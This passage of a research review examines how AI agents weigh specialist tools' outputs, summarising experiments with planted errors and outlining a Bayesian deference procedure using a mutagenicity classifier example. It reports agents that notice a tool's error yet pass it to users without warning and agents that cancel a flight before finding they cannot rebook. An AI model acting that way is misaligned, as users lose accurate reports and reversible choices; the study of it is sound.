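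They then trained a router on four warning signs: how far the linked papers agree, the network's confidence, the number of links, and how far the neighbours disagree. It scored 49.6%. To see whether a better router would help, they used two methods to estimate the best score possible from the same signs. One found the 31 most similar past cases and chose whichever option had done best on them. It scored 53.7%, their best result. The other sorted papers into coarse groups and scored 50.8%. Both methods scored about 47% when the signs were shuffled, so the signs contain real information. But by these estimates, the signs recover only between a sixth and a third of the 17.5-point gap. On a second collection, Wikipedia articles about computer science, the share was about 12% to 14%.

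Wang and Vemuri conclude that the router is limited by the information available and not just by its design. That conclusion applies to these four signs, which all come from the same citation graph and labels that the network had already learned from. The clinicians' intuitions also failed on this kind of evidence, which is unlike the broken leg. A router that could read the abstract, or find out what journal had published the paper, might do better, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

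The agents were also small and old. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and 7 billion parameters is far fewer than current leading models have. The instructions told the agent to consult its tools before answering, so the experiment shows how agents use a tool's output but little about whether they would have asked for it. The instructions were in Chinese, but Qwen agreed with the network just as often (97.8%) when Wang and Vemuri repeated the test in English.

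Two other models of the same size deferred much less in the English test. Mistral agreed with the network on 53% of papers and OLMo on 60%, so near-total copying is partly specific to Qwen. Both were less accurate than the network, which was right on 49% of these papers, compared with 32% for the Mistral agent and 36% for the OLMo agent. The difference must come entirely from papers where the agent and the network disagreed. On those papers, the network was right about 36 percentage points more often than Mistral and about 33 points more often than OLMo.

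### Choosing between specialists and rejecting them all

Overruling is easier when the agent has a second specialist to side with. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, gave two small general models a photograph of a leaf and the verdicts of two image classifiers. The classifiers disagreed on 41.7% of 252 test photographs from the internet. On the photographs where they disagreed, one of the general models, Qwen3.5, beat the better classifier by 7.6 points, a gain of only about eight photographs. The classifiers almost never disagreed on pictures that a field robot took at two stages of a Cornell project. There, the best general-model result was 0.5 points below the better classifier at one stage and 0.6 points above it at the other.

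When a general model rejected both classifiers and named a disease of its own, it was right between 0% and 17.6% of the time. Choosing between two classifiers that disagree is much safer, because at least one must be wrong and the other is often right. To reject both, the general model has to assume that both specialists are wrong, whether they made the same mistake or different ones, and that it can detect this. When two mutagenicity tools give opposite results, one of them must be right, and the agent can check which tool does better on that kind of molecule.

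Models many times larger also fail to overrule a specialist that is worse at the whole task, which should be the easiest case. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built four scientific tasks for agents that could run published specialist models in a sandbox. In three tasks the specialist was much better than the language model. The fourth consisted of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, and its specialist was an 8-billion-parameter astronomy model called AstroSage. AstroSage answered 67.1% of the questions correctly and the language model alone answered 96.7%, so the correct policy was to ignore the specialist completely.

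The agents, which ran on Qwen3.5 models with up to 397 billion parameters, used AstroSage anyway in 99.8% of 2,160 runs, and the average score was 68.5%. Almost all of them used it even when the task description didn't mention it and they had to find it in the sandbox. Some of the 96.7% may come from memory, since the questions belong to a public benchmark, but an agent that answered directly would have had the same memory to draw on. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may assume a specialist must be better, or may never think of testing their own answers. A folder full of scientific models is also a strong hint that the experimenter expects the agent to use them.

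Two of the models tested later, including Step-3.7-Flash from another developer, could use a tool that scored their current answers against the answer key, but even that raised the astronomy scores only slightly. Asking the agents to check their work had little effect across the four tasks, and in about three quarters of runs they checked only that the answer was in the right format.

### What deference costs and what it saves

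The agents in these experiments usually did better by deferring than by using their own judgement. Mistral and OLMo lost 17 and 13 points by departing from the network, while the best selection method Wang and Vemuri could build would have gained under 6 points over following it. Most bail judges would also have done better to follow the algorithm. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* gives agents deliberately corrupted results, but the network and the bail algorithm made only their ordinary mistakes, and the agents and most judges could not pick these out well enough to gain by overruling them.

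This supports deferring to a specialist only after checking that it is better than the agent on the kind of question at hand. The astronomy agents lost 28 points by deferring without that check. When the difference is large, the check can take few questions. If AstroSage and the language model make unrelated mistakes, a trial on 20 questions with known answers would put the language model ahead more than 99% of the time. Detecting a difference of a few points would take hundreds of questions.

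The evidence also doesn't rule out overruling a predictor because of a fact like the broken leg. The minority of judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done so with information it lacked, as do the intensive-care doctors. The evidence counts against preemption as a universal rule, and supports treating each type of overruling as unproven until it has a track record. A developer might let an agent overrule a classifier when the agent finds an Ames test result for the same molecule, and log the agent's other objections without acting on them.

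The developer can then use Meehl's test to decide which other objections to act on. Suppose the laboratory has tested 10 of the agent's objections based on sister compounds, and the agent was right in 7. With a uniform prior, the probability that such objections are right more than half the time is 0.89. If the agent was right in 26 of 40, the probability is 0.97. An agent that objects to one verdict in 50 would have to work through 2,000 molecules to collect 40 objections. But the laboratory has to test only the 40 disputed molecules, because the agent and the classifier agree on the rest, so the choice of policy makes no difference there.

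## Whether present agents can weigh a tool's output

A developer who accepts the total evidence view might write "weigh the tool's output against what you know" into an agent's instructions. How well that rule works depends on how well the agent weighs evidence. An agent that copies whatever a tool returns will do so under any rule, so the choice between preemption and Bayesian updating makes no difference to its answers. Wang and Vemuri's small agents came close to doing this. The larger models that Akke and colleagues tested instead overreacted to each new batch of data.

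### Broken tools

Researchers usually test whether agents can weigh a tool's output by breaking the tool on purpose. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator's answer that had been altered by replacing a digit, changing its size or flipping its sign. The models often copied the wrong number, and their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their accuracy without a calculator. A short warning that the tool can make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. Those models are now several generations old, and later experiments found much smaller gains from warnings.

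The most detailed recent test is by Yang, Song and colleagues, in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models three tools and planted plausible errors in what the tools returned:

- *Web search.* The agents answered 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results to support an answer that was once true or is easy to confuse with the right one, such as naming Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor.
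- *Sub-agent.* The agents asked a second language model to summarise documents. Each summary had one false headline claim, for example that the Transformer, the standard design for language models, uses convolution instead of attention.
- *Code executor.* The agents wrote programs to solve 300 calculations. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped the sign in half of the problems.

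The adoption rate is how often an agent's final answer contains the planted error. Adoption isn't always a mistake, because an agent that doesn't know the chancellor's name has good reason to believe a search result. Displacement is a clearer sign of failure because it counts adoption only on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Answers correct without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Displacement of correct answers |
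|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. Stronger models did better but still often switched to the planted error. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 answered 90 of the search questions, and the error replaced 33% to 40% of their correct answers. The intervals are wide (14% to 55% for Sonnet 5) because there were so few questions.

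The agents usually caught errors that were easy to spot. They adopted 56% of the code executor's wrong numbers when the sign was right and 15% when the sign was wrong. They adopted 13% of wrong sums and 57% of wrong logarithms. When the search results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, they adopted it 12.6% of the time. A mutagenicity classifier's errors can't be spotted this way, because a wrong "mutagenic" looks the same as a right one.

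These rates don't mean that the agents would do better without tools, because the altered results were always false, while a real search engine is mostly right. For the six models that Yang and colleagues used in their further tests, accuracy on the search questions averaged 53% without the tool and 94% with correct results. The models adopted the planted answer 75% of the time, so with altered results they were right at most 25% of the time. On these figures, searching would stop improving accuracy only if somewhere between 44% and 60% of results were false. For the code executor the threshold is between 14% and 35%, lower because the models can do most of the arithmetic themselves.

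### How much of its own view an agent keeps

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the weighing itself. They ran more than ten million trials with 12 models in eight domains, including genetics and molecular biology. They first recorded how probable each model found each possible answer with no outside evidence. Then they showed it an answer from a tool or a user and measured how the probabilities moved. Their results fit a simple rule:

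log odds after = w × log odds before + effect of the evidence.

An agent that follows Bayes' rule gives its own prior full weight (w = 1). On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they measured. The models gave their priors less weight when the answer came from a tool than when a user stated the same number.

In the running example, an agent could read the classifier's record correctly, and so multiply the odds by 8.5 after a "mutagenic" verdict, but still give its own prior too little weight.

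| Weight on the agent's own prior | Credence after the flag, starting from 0.30 | Credence after the flag, starting from 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Neglecting the prior barely changes the estimate for the suspect molecule, but it makes the molecule that the agent had good reason to think harmless look like a probable mutagen, even though the alarm is probably false. The weights come from arithmetic, so the table only illustrates their effect in chemistry. But with any weight below 1, the error would be largest where the agent was most confident beforehand.

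Kawada and Kellis also found that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was already somewhat likely to give that answer itself. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. If a calculator returns 138, checking the last digit exposes the error, but 137 passes that check. If the model tends to make the same mistake, the calculator's answer seems to confirm it. This is a problem for an agent whose specialist learned from the same published data. Their shared mistakes already limit what the agent can add, and the agent is also least likely to question them.

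Some models should trust their tools more than they do, and others less. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven older models the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions, and those of QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 75.4%. In conflicts where exactly one answer was right, GPT-4o's tool answer was right 73% of the time, whereas QwQ's memory was right 86% of the time. Always following the tool would help GPT-4o and hurt QwQ. Some of QwQ's wrong tool answers probably came from calling the tools badly, but the user gets a wrong answer either way. In the same study, neither warning the models about misinformation nor giving them extra documents reliably resolved the conflicts.

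### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Agents often notice that a tool's output is wrong and pass it on to the user anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models gave the user a false number from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned a conflict or something suspicious in 88% and 96% of these runs, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and code answers that contained a planted error included a warning about it. Excluding one model, Muse Glimmer, the figure was 1.5%.

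Kawada and Kellis found the same split between checking an answer and using it. When they asked a model whether a proposed answer was valid, it could often tell that it wasn't. But when they showed it the same answers while it was solving the problems, it adopted 93% to 100% of the answers it had rejected on logic problems, and up to 99.4% on scientific ones. So a developer can't assume that a model that can spot bad predictions will ignore them in its own work.

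In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on longer tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In most of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan made one tool call go wrong. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout. Others returned a normal-looking result with wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a normal-looking wrong result. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly.

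The false alarms make the agents' complaints weak evidence of an error. A complaint is only 2.2 times as likely after a silent error as after a correct result (58.8% against 26.8%). If a tool is wrong on one call in ten, about 80% of the complaints will be about correct results, so an agent that overruled the tool whenever it complained would mostly be replacing right answers.

It is less clear whether extra reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often, but were no better at ending the task in the right state. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, two sizes of Qwen3 adopted plausible errors from all three tools less often with reasoning switched on. For the larger model using search, the rate fell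 from 76% to 58%. The two measures differ because Kraishan's depends on what the agent wrote after the fault, so an agent that noticed the fault without mentioning it counts as having missed it.

Agents can also notice a problem too late, after taking an action that can't be undone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and stop in the other, for example because a tool has failed or two sources conflict. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight, then discovered and reported that they couldn't rebook it.

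### The authority of packaging

Part of a tool's influence comes from how its output looks. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could predict, search for more information or decline. They predicted 24.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 37.6% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. When Aggarwal invented every number on the panel, the models predicted 36.8% of the time.

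The average comes from a few models. Three of the 12 were strongly affected by the panel and two weakly. Four never made a prediction with any panel, and three made predictions regardless of the panel. The panel also changed the models' actions more than their stated probabilities, which hardly moved. When Aggarwal first asked whether the question was answerable, the models said no 90% of the time, and then made a prediction on only 0.4% of those questions.

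Agents also respond to the source and tone of a claim. The research agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) adopted a false claim 61.0% of the time when it appeared in something like a scientific paper, and 37.5% of the time when it appeared in a social media post. Favouring papers is sensible, since they are more reliable than posts on average. The results in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), where one model answered questions accompanied by a misleading note, are harder to defend. A hedged note from another participant raised the model's error rate from 0.9% to 6.6%, while an assertive note from the session organiser in the same position raised it to 49.9%. Warnings only partly help. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a hint on a web page still shifted two models towards its answer after they were warned not to trust the page, even when the page credited the hint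 to "my dog".

Researchers disagree about whether a tool's output carries more authority than ordinary text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, six models adopted 40.2% of a code executor's wrong numbers, but only 1.8% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. On search questions, the two rates were nearly equal (75.4% and 77.4%). *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports close to the opposite, in a setting much nearer to a real specialist. Agents that had already read a scan correctly switched to a false finding in 77% to 89% of cases when it was presented as a quotation from a radiologist, and in 8% to 83% when it was presented as tool output. That pilot used only 20 cases and one vendor's models.

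The results probably conflict because the conditions differ in more than the source. For instance, Yang and colleagues' executor prompt told the agents to "use the tool to solve the problem", which gave them a good reason to report what the tool returned. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) points out that a tool result also has its own format, its own place in the conversation and a link to the agent's request, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of the source. It also describes how an agent can write down an unchecked claim that a later session retrieves from storage as a tidy record with an identifier and a timestamp. On a drug project, an agent could in this way mistake its own earlier guess of 0.30 for independent evidence.

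### Do agents use a track record they are given?

All three views about deference assume that an agent can use what it knows about a specialist's reliability. Yang and colleagues tested this by attaching a reliability label to each altered search result and instructing six models to consider the label.

| Label on the search results | Adoption of the planted error |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
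| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| "Low" | 70.3% |
| "High" | 74.9% |

The models moved in the right direction, but only slightly. The difference between "Low" and "High" was about 4 points, and all six models adopted fewer errors under "Low". The difference between 0.10 and 0.95 was only about 2 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models could answer about 53% of the questions without searching, so if they had kept those answers when a source was supposedly right one time in ten, adoption could not have been much above 47%. When the models were not told to consider the labels, none of the labels had a significant effect.

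The models' behavior is partly excusable because the researchers made up the labels and the prompt didn't explain where they came from. A model with no answer of its own may also do best by copying a source that is right only 10% of the time. But a real agent will often have a reliability figure from a developer and no way to check it either.

A specialist's own confidence score may not help either. Sun and colleagues also tested a real specialist, an object detector that a household robot uses to find things in a room. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to judge whether its detections were good enough for the task. Adding the detector's confidence scores and a warning about errors made the judgements slightly worse in all four comparisons, by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale.

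Agents make much better use of facts that bear directly on the answer. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that returned 20 documents under the heading "Found 20 document(s)" when the database held 4,772 matches, so an agent reading the output could not know about the rest. Adding the missing information to such outputs cut unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points. Similarly, a mutagenicity classifier's output could include the fact that its training set contained no peptides, and an agent might respond to that better than to a reliability of 0.60.

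The best evidence that a model can use a track record still comes from Chu and Huang, whose strongest model chose optimally in nearly all of their decision problems. Those problems consisted entirely of probabilities and costs, whereas the label in the search experiment was one small field beside five paragraphs of fluent text.

### Attempts to fix it

Yang and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. The "compare" prompt told the agent to compare the tool's output with its own knowledge, the "verify" prompt told it to make one more, different check whenever the two conflicted, and the "disclose" prompt told it to report conflicts to the user. The table shows each prompt's effect, in percentage points, relative to the original instructions. The first figure in each cell is the change in accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the change in how often the agent adopted the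 planted error when the tool was wrong.

| Prompt | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 / −7.8 | −4.4 / −9.7 | +0.2 / −9.0 |
| Verify | 0 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −3.8 | +0.1 / −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 / −3.4 | −1.7 / −1.0 | +0.1 / −1.6 |

The compare prompt expresses the total evidence view in one sentence. On search, it cut adoption of false results by about 8 points but lowered accuracy by about 3 points when the results were correct. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, the prompt would improve overall accuracy only if at least 30% of search results were false. One model, Qwen3-30B, relied on search results so much less that its accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The verify prompt barely reduced accuracy, but it helps only when the agent has a second way to check. Kraishan tried a similar instruction asking agents to check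 each result, but they noticed silent errors 60.6% of the time without it and 59.6% with it. That test covered two models from one family.

Yang and colleagues trained three open models on a few hundred search examples, with mixed results. Training on successful runs lowered all three models' accuracy when the search results were correct, and it also raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption of wrong results by 12 points. Training the models to prefer the answer that resisted the error in each pair lowered adoption by 1 to 5 points and accuracy by up to 1.7 points. Rewarding right answers kept accuracy roughly level but moved adoption by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. A few hundred examples is very few, so training on more might work better.

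Aggarwal had more success with a narrower goal. After training on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins and jars, a small model stopped making any predictions on the unanswerable share-price questions. This behaviour carried over to three new subjects, but disappeared when the model had to answer in a format that left no room for reasoning.

Yang and colleagues also examined three models' internal activity as they read the code executor's output. A simple classifier trained on this activity could tell accepted correct outputs from accepted false ones almost perfectly (0.993 to 1.000, where guessing scores 0.5), so the models accepted false outputs even though their activity distinguished them from correct ones. Yang and colleagues then added the difference between the two activity patterns to the models' activity as they worked, a method called activation steering. In Qwen3-30B,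 mild steering cut adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy with false outputs from 23% to 29%, without lowering accuracy with correct outputs. Strong steering cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs fell from 100% to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, even mild steering lowered accuracy with false outputs, from 17% to 7%.

### Missing specialists

In most of these experiments, the broken tool was a search engine, a summariser or a calculator. Few used a real specialist predictor making its ordinary mistakes. Wang and Vemuri did so with their citation network, and Wiedmann and colleagues with an astronomy model. Neither study was designed to measure how an agent's credence responds to a specialist's track record.

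An agent can often redo a calculator's work itself, but it can't redo a specialist's toxicity prediction. The agents adopted more planted errors on logarithms than on sums, and more on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones (77% against 60%), so they may copy a specialist even more often. Copying could be the right policy, since the specialist is usually the better predictor.

Real errors also come in patterns, such as a classifier's weakness on peptides, and an agent that knows the literature could learn to expect them. Planted errors have no such pattern, so these tests can't show whether an agent would trust the classifier on one kind of molecule and doubt it on another. They also mostly score the final answer and not the agent's confidence. An agent that raised its probability of mutagenicity from 0.02 to 0.15 after a flag and one that stayed at 0.02 would both answer "not mutagenic",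 though only the first has weighed the evidence.

None of these studies gave an agent a real classifier's sensitivity and specificity and checked whether its credence ended up close to the value Bayes' rule gives. The reliability labels came closest to a direct test, and the models mostly ignored the number. The models that Yang and colleagues, Kraishan, and Kawada and Kellis tested are also weaker than the strongest ones now available, which may weigh evidence better.

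## What calibrated deference would look like in practice

Language models weigh a tool's output unreliably, so a fixed procedure is safer than leaving the weighing to the model's own reasoning. The agent records its own estimate before calling the specialist, looks up the specialist's record on similar inputs, judges whether the input is inside the specialist's validity domain, combines the evidence, decides, and tells the user about any disagreement. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but only one or two at a time.

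### Before the call

Before seeing the classifier's output, the agent writes down its credence that the molecule is mutagenic (0.30 in the running example) and its reasons. It does this first because the language models that Tiwari and colleagues tested added only about half as much to a forecast when they saw it before making their own. The reasons show how far the agent's estimate overlaps with the classifier's.

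Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, tested how well language models estimate their own uncertainty. They showed seven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, between 30 and 1,000 molecules with measured properties, then asked them to predict the values for new molecules and give a standard deviation for each prediction. On the three datasets that the models had not memorised, the stated uncertainty only weakly predicted the size of the errors. The rank correlation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 would mean that a larger stated uncertainty always went with a larger error. Uncertainty estimates from conventional chemistry methods were no better at predicting errors.

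With 30 examples, though, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than every conventional method. On lipophilicity (how strongly a molecule prefers fat to water), its error was half that of TabPFN, a model specialised for small tables of data. The lead shrank as the number of examples grew. An agent's estimate can therefore deserve weight when data are scarce, but the agent's own doubts are a poor guide to which estimates to distrust.

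On the fourth dataset, which covers solubility, six of the seven models showed signs of recalling the published values. An agent that recalls a measurement should find the source and record the value as a measurement. If it can't find the source, the memory may be a hallucination.

The agent then needs two separate lookups, because a specialist can go wrong for two reasons, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous if the specialist can't separate the possible answers for inputs like it, for instance because mutagens and harmless molecules have the same descriptors. It is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. The agent can detect ambiguity from the specialist's record on similar inputs, where errors are common. It usually can't detect novelty this way, because inputs unlike the training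 data are rare in the test data too, so it also has to measure the input's distance from the training data.

Neither problem automatically favours the agent's own view. *Beyond the Vote* compared four open language models with a vote among the eight most similar labelled examples, on 19 tabular datasets. Overall, the vote was right 85.5% of the time and the best language model 85.3%. When the eight examples split four against four, three of the models beat the vote, the best by 3.6 percentage points. But in the 20% of split cases furthest from the labelled examples, all four models did worse than the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 points. When the record is mixed, an agent can reasonably lean towards its own judgement if the record comes from very similar cases.

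The agent can measure a molecule's novelty before paying for a call to the classifier, because this requires only the input. Suppose that wrongly dropping a safe molecule and wrongly advancing a mutagenic one each count as a loss of 1. If the agent's credence that the molecule is mutagenic is 0.30 and it has no classifier, it advances the molecule at an expected loss of 0.30. If the molecule is inside the classifier's domain, following the classifier lowers the expected loss to 0.115, a reduction of 0.185. If the molecule is outside the domain, where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the agent's credence becomes 0.39 after a positive result or 0.22 after a negative one. Both are below 0.5, so the agent advances the molecule either way and the call has no value.

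No single party has all the numbers that the procedure needs:

| Number | Who supplies it | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own credence | The agent, whose developer checks past credences against outcomes | Start from the share of mutagens among similar molecules |
| The classifier's sensitivity and false-alarm rate | The tool's developer or, better, an independent tester | Run the tool on molecules with known results, or borrow the average for similar tools |
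| The probability that the molecule is inside the domain | The agent, using the training molecules that the tool's developer published | Work out the decision at both extremes |
| The overlap between the agent's reasons and the classifier's | The agent's developer, using past cases that both have judged | Work out the decision at both extremes |
| The cost of each mistake | The project team | Give the user the credence and leave the decision to them |

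Using average error rates is better than guessing. With the averages from the last Japanese batch, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.85 and raises the agent's credence from 0.30 to 0.55. Anyone who tests the tool themselves should use molecules it did not train on, because otherwise its record will look too good.

Calculating the result at both extremes often shows that a missing number doesn't affect the decision. After a flag, the agent's credence is 0.59 if its reasons overlap completely with the classifier's and 0.78 if they don't overlap at all. A project that drops anything above 0.5 would drop the molecule in either case. The domain question gives 0.39 or 0.78, which lead to different decisions, so the agent should focus on that question.

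### Combining the numbers

The combination takes a few multiplications, which a short script should do, because the models that Kawada and Kellis tested neglected the agent's prior. If the flagged molecule is equally likely to be inside or outside the domain, the script returns 0.55.

When the specialist returns a number, a developer can also fit the combination to past cases. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, start from a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. A system that must use the forecast unchanged might reasonably refuse to buy it, although subtracting the usual error would make it valuable. In their method, the learner holds its own prediction h, pays for the specialist's answer M, and outputs

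M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The learner fixes Δ before it sees the answer, using the specialist's past errors. The weights for overlapping estimates are a simple case of this, in which Δ is a fixed fraction of the disagreement.

On four test streams, this method had a lower combined total of errors and fees than seven methods that used the purchased answers unchanged. But the learner saw the true value after every round. A drug discovery team learns the true values only for the molecules it tests in the laboratory, so the method's corrections would improve much more slowly there.

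### What the mistakes cost

A credence becomes a decision once somebody says how bad each mistake would be. Let D be the cost of dropping a safe molecule and A the cost of advancing a mutagenic one. At a credence of p, dropping the molecule has an expected cost of (1 − p)D and advancing it has an expected cost of pA. Dropping is cheaper when

p > D / (D + A).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The agent drops the molecule at 0.78 and keeps it at 0.39. At 0.55 it also drops the molecule, but it will be wrong 45% of the time.

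Running a laboratory test first can be better than taking either action immediately. A test that settled the question would eliminate the expected loss from the better action, so at a probability of 0.55 it is worth up to 0.45 of the loss from a mistake. Real Ames tests are less reliable. If laboratories err independently, and equally often on mutagens and harmless molecules, their 85% agreement rate implies that a single run is right about 92% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of test would reduce the expected loss, with D set to 1.

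| Cost of advancing a mutagen | Credence after the flag | Cheaper action | Most a decisive test could save | What one ordinary Ames run saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | Drop | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.55 | Drop | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.39 | Keep | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.78 | Drop | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Drop | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.39 | Drop | 0.61 | 0.43 |

If dropping a good candidate and keeping a bad one would each cost the project $100,000, an Ames test is worth up to about $37,000 when the predicted probability is 0.55.

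If advancing a mutagen is four times as bad as losing a safe molecule, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the domain question no longer affects the decision, because 0.39, 0.55 and 0.78 are all above it. The agent's original 0.30 was also above it, so the flag doesn't change the decision, and only a "non-mutagenic" verdict could have led the agent to keep the molecule. That verdict would lower the credence to 0.07 inside the domain and 0.22 outside, so the agent should keep the molecule unless it is at least 88% sure that the molecule is outside.

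The zero in the table comes from the same threshold. If the credence starts at 0.78, a negative Ames run would lower it only to 0.24, so the project would drop the molecule anyway and waste the price of the run. It should either drop the molecule immediately or pay for a more thorough test.

### Telling the user

Agents often notice a conflict with a specialist and don't tell the user. The procedure should therefore end with a report to the user, even when the agent follows the specialist. The report should include the classifier's verdict and record, the agent's own estimate and reasons, the combined credence, and the test that would settle the question. For the flagged molecule, the agent would tell the chemist that the classifier classified it as mutagenic, that the agent's own estimate was 0.30 because of related compounds, that the molecule may lie outside the classifier's training data,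 and that an Ames test is worth ordering.

The report should also say which step each figure came from, because a user who sees only the final figure can't tell which tool to doubt. In one experiment in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Their accuracy was above 98% when both tools gave correct outputs, and fell to between 20% and 26% when the researchers altered the outputs of both.

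Users would soon learn to ignore an agent that reported every small difference, especially since agents also dispute a fair share of correct results. A sensible rule is to report a disagreement when the agent's estimate and the specialist's output fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent's estimate of 0.30 conflicts with the classifier's "mutagenic" label, so the agent would report it. At 0.2, both favour dropping the molecule, so there is nothing to report.

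### Learning from data when to defer

A developer can train a system to decide when to defer, instead of looking up each number. The simplest version is the reject option, which the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. A classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty c, while a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. It should then answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c, or 80% when c is 0.2. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes the true probabilities are known and does badly when the estimates are far off, which is a serious limitation for language models.

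*ReDAct* (2026) applies a threshold of this kind to agents. A small, cheap model proposes each action and passes the step to a larger model when its uncertainty is too high. The threshold doesn't account for where the larger model is strong or weak. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) explains why that matters. Suppose a model that detects skin cancer is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under a reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

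Madras and colleagues call their alternative learning to defer. It trains the model on the mistakes of the whole system:

total loss = sum over cases of (1 − s) × model's loss + s × (expert's loss + γ).

Here s is 1 if the model defers on a case and 0 if it answers, and γ is the penalty for deferring. If the expert's loss is the same on every case, the formula reduces to the reject option. In that work the learner is software and the expert is usually a person, but the formula also fits a general model that defers to a specialist predictor.

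Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule for when all mistakes are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on this input as the model's own best answer. In the running example, the agent's best answer is "not mutagenic", which has a 0.70 chance of being right. Given the agent's prior, the classifier has a 0.885 chance of being right inside its domain and a 0.60 chance outside it. The agent should therefore defer if the molecule is inside the domain and otherwise answer for itself. If the agent is unsure, the classifier and the agent's own answer are equally likely to be right when the molecule has a 0.35 probability of being inside. At that probability, a flag would raise the agent's credence that the molecule is mutagenic to 0.5.

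The true number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total share of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer", and its loss on each training case is

−log(share of the true answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

A larger share on the true answer reduces the loss, and a larger share on "defer" also reduces it, but only when the expert is right. With enough data, each option's share becomes proportional to its chance of being right. Inside the expert's domain, "mutagenic", "not mutagenic" and "defer" would get 0.16, 0.37 and 0.47, so the model defers. Outside it, they would get 0.19, 0.44 and 0.38, so the model answers "not mutagenic".

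Training requires the input, the true answer and the expert's answer for each case. In a picture-sorting task with 2,000 training images, this method was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a method that modelled its own accuracy and the expert's separately, then compared the two models' confidence. In another test, only 5,000 of 55,000 images came with an expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict the expert's errors, used its predictions for the other 50,000 images, and reached 96.3%, compared with 95.2% for the simulated expert alone.

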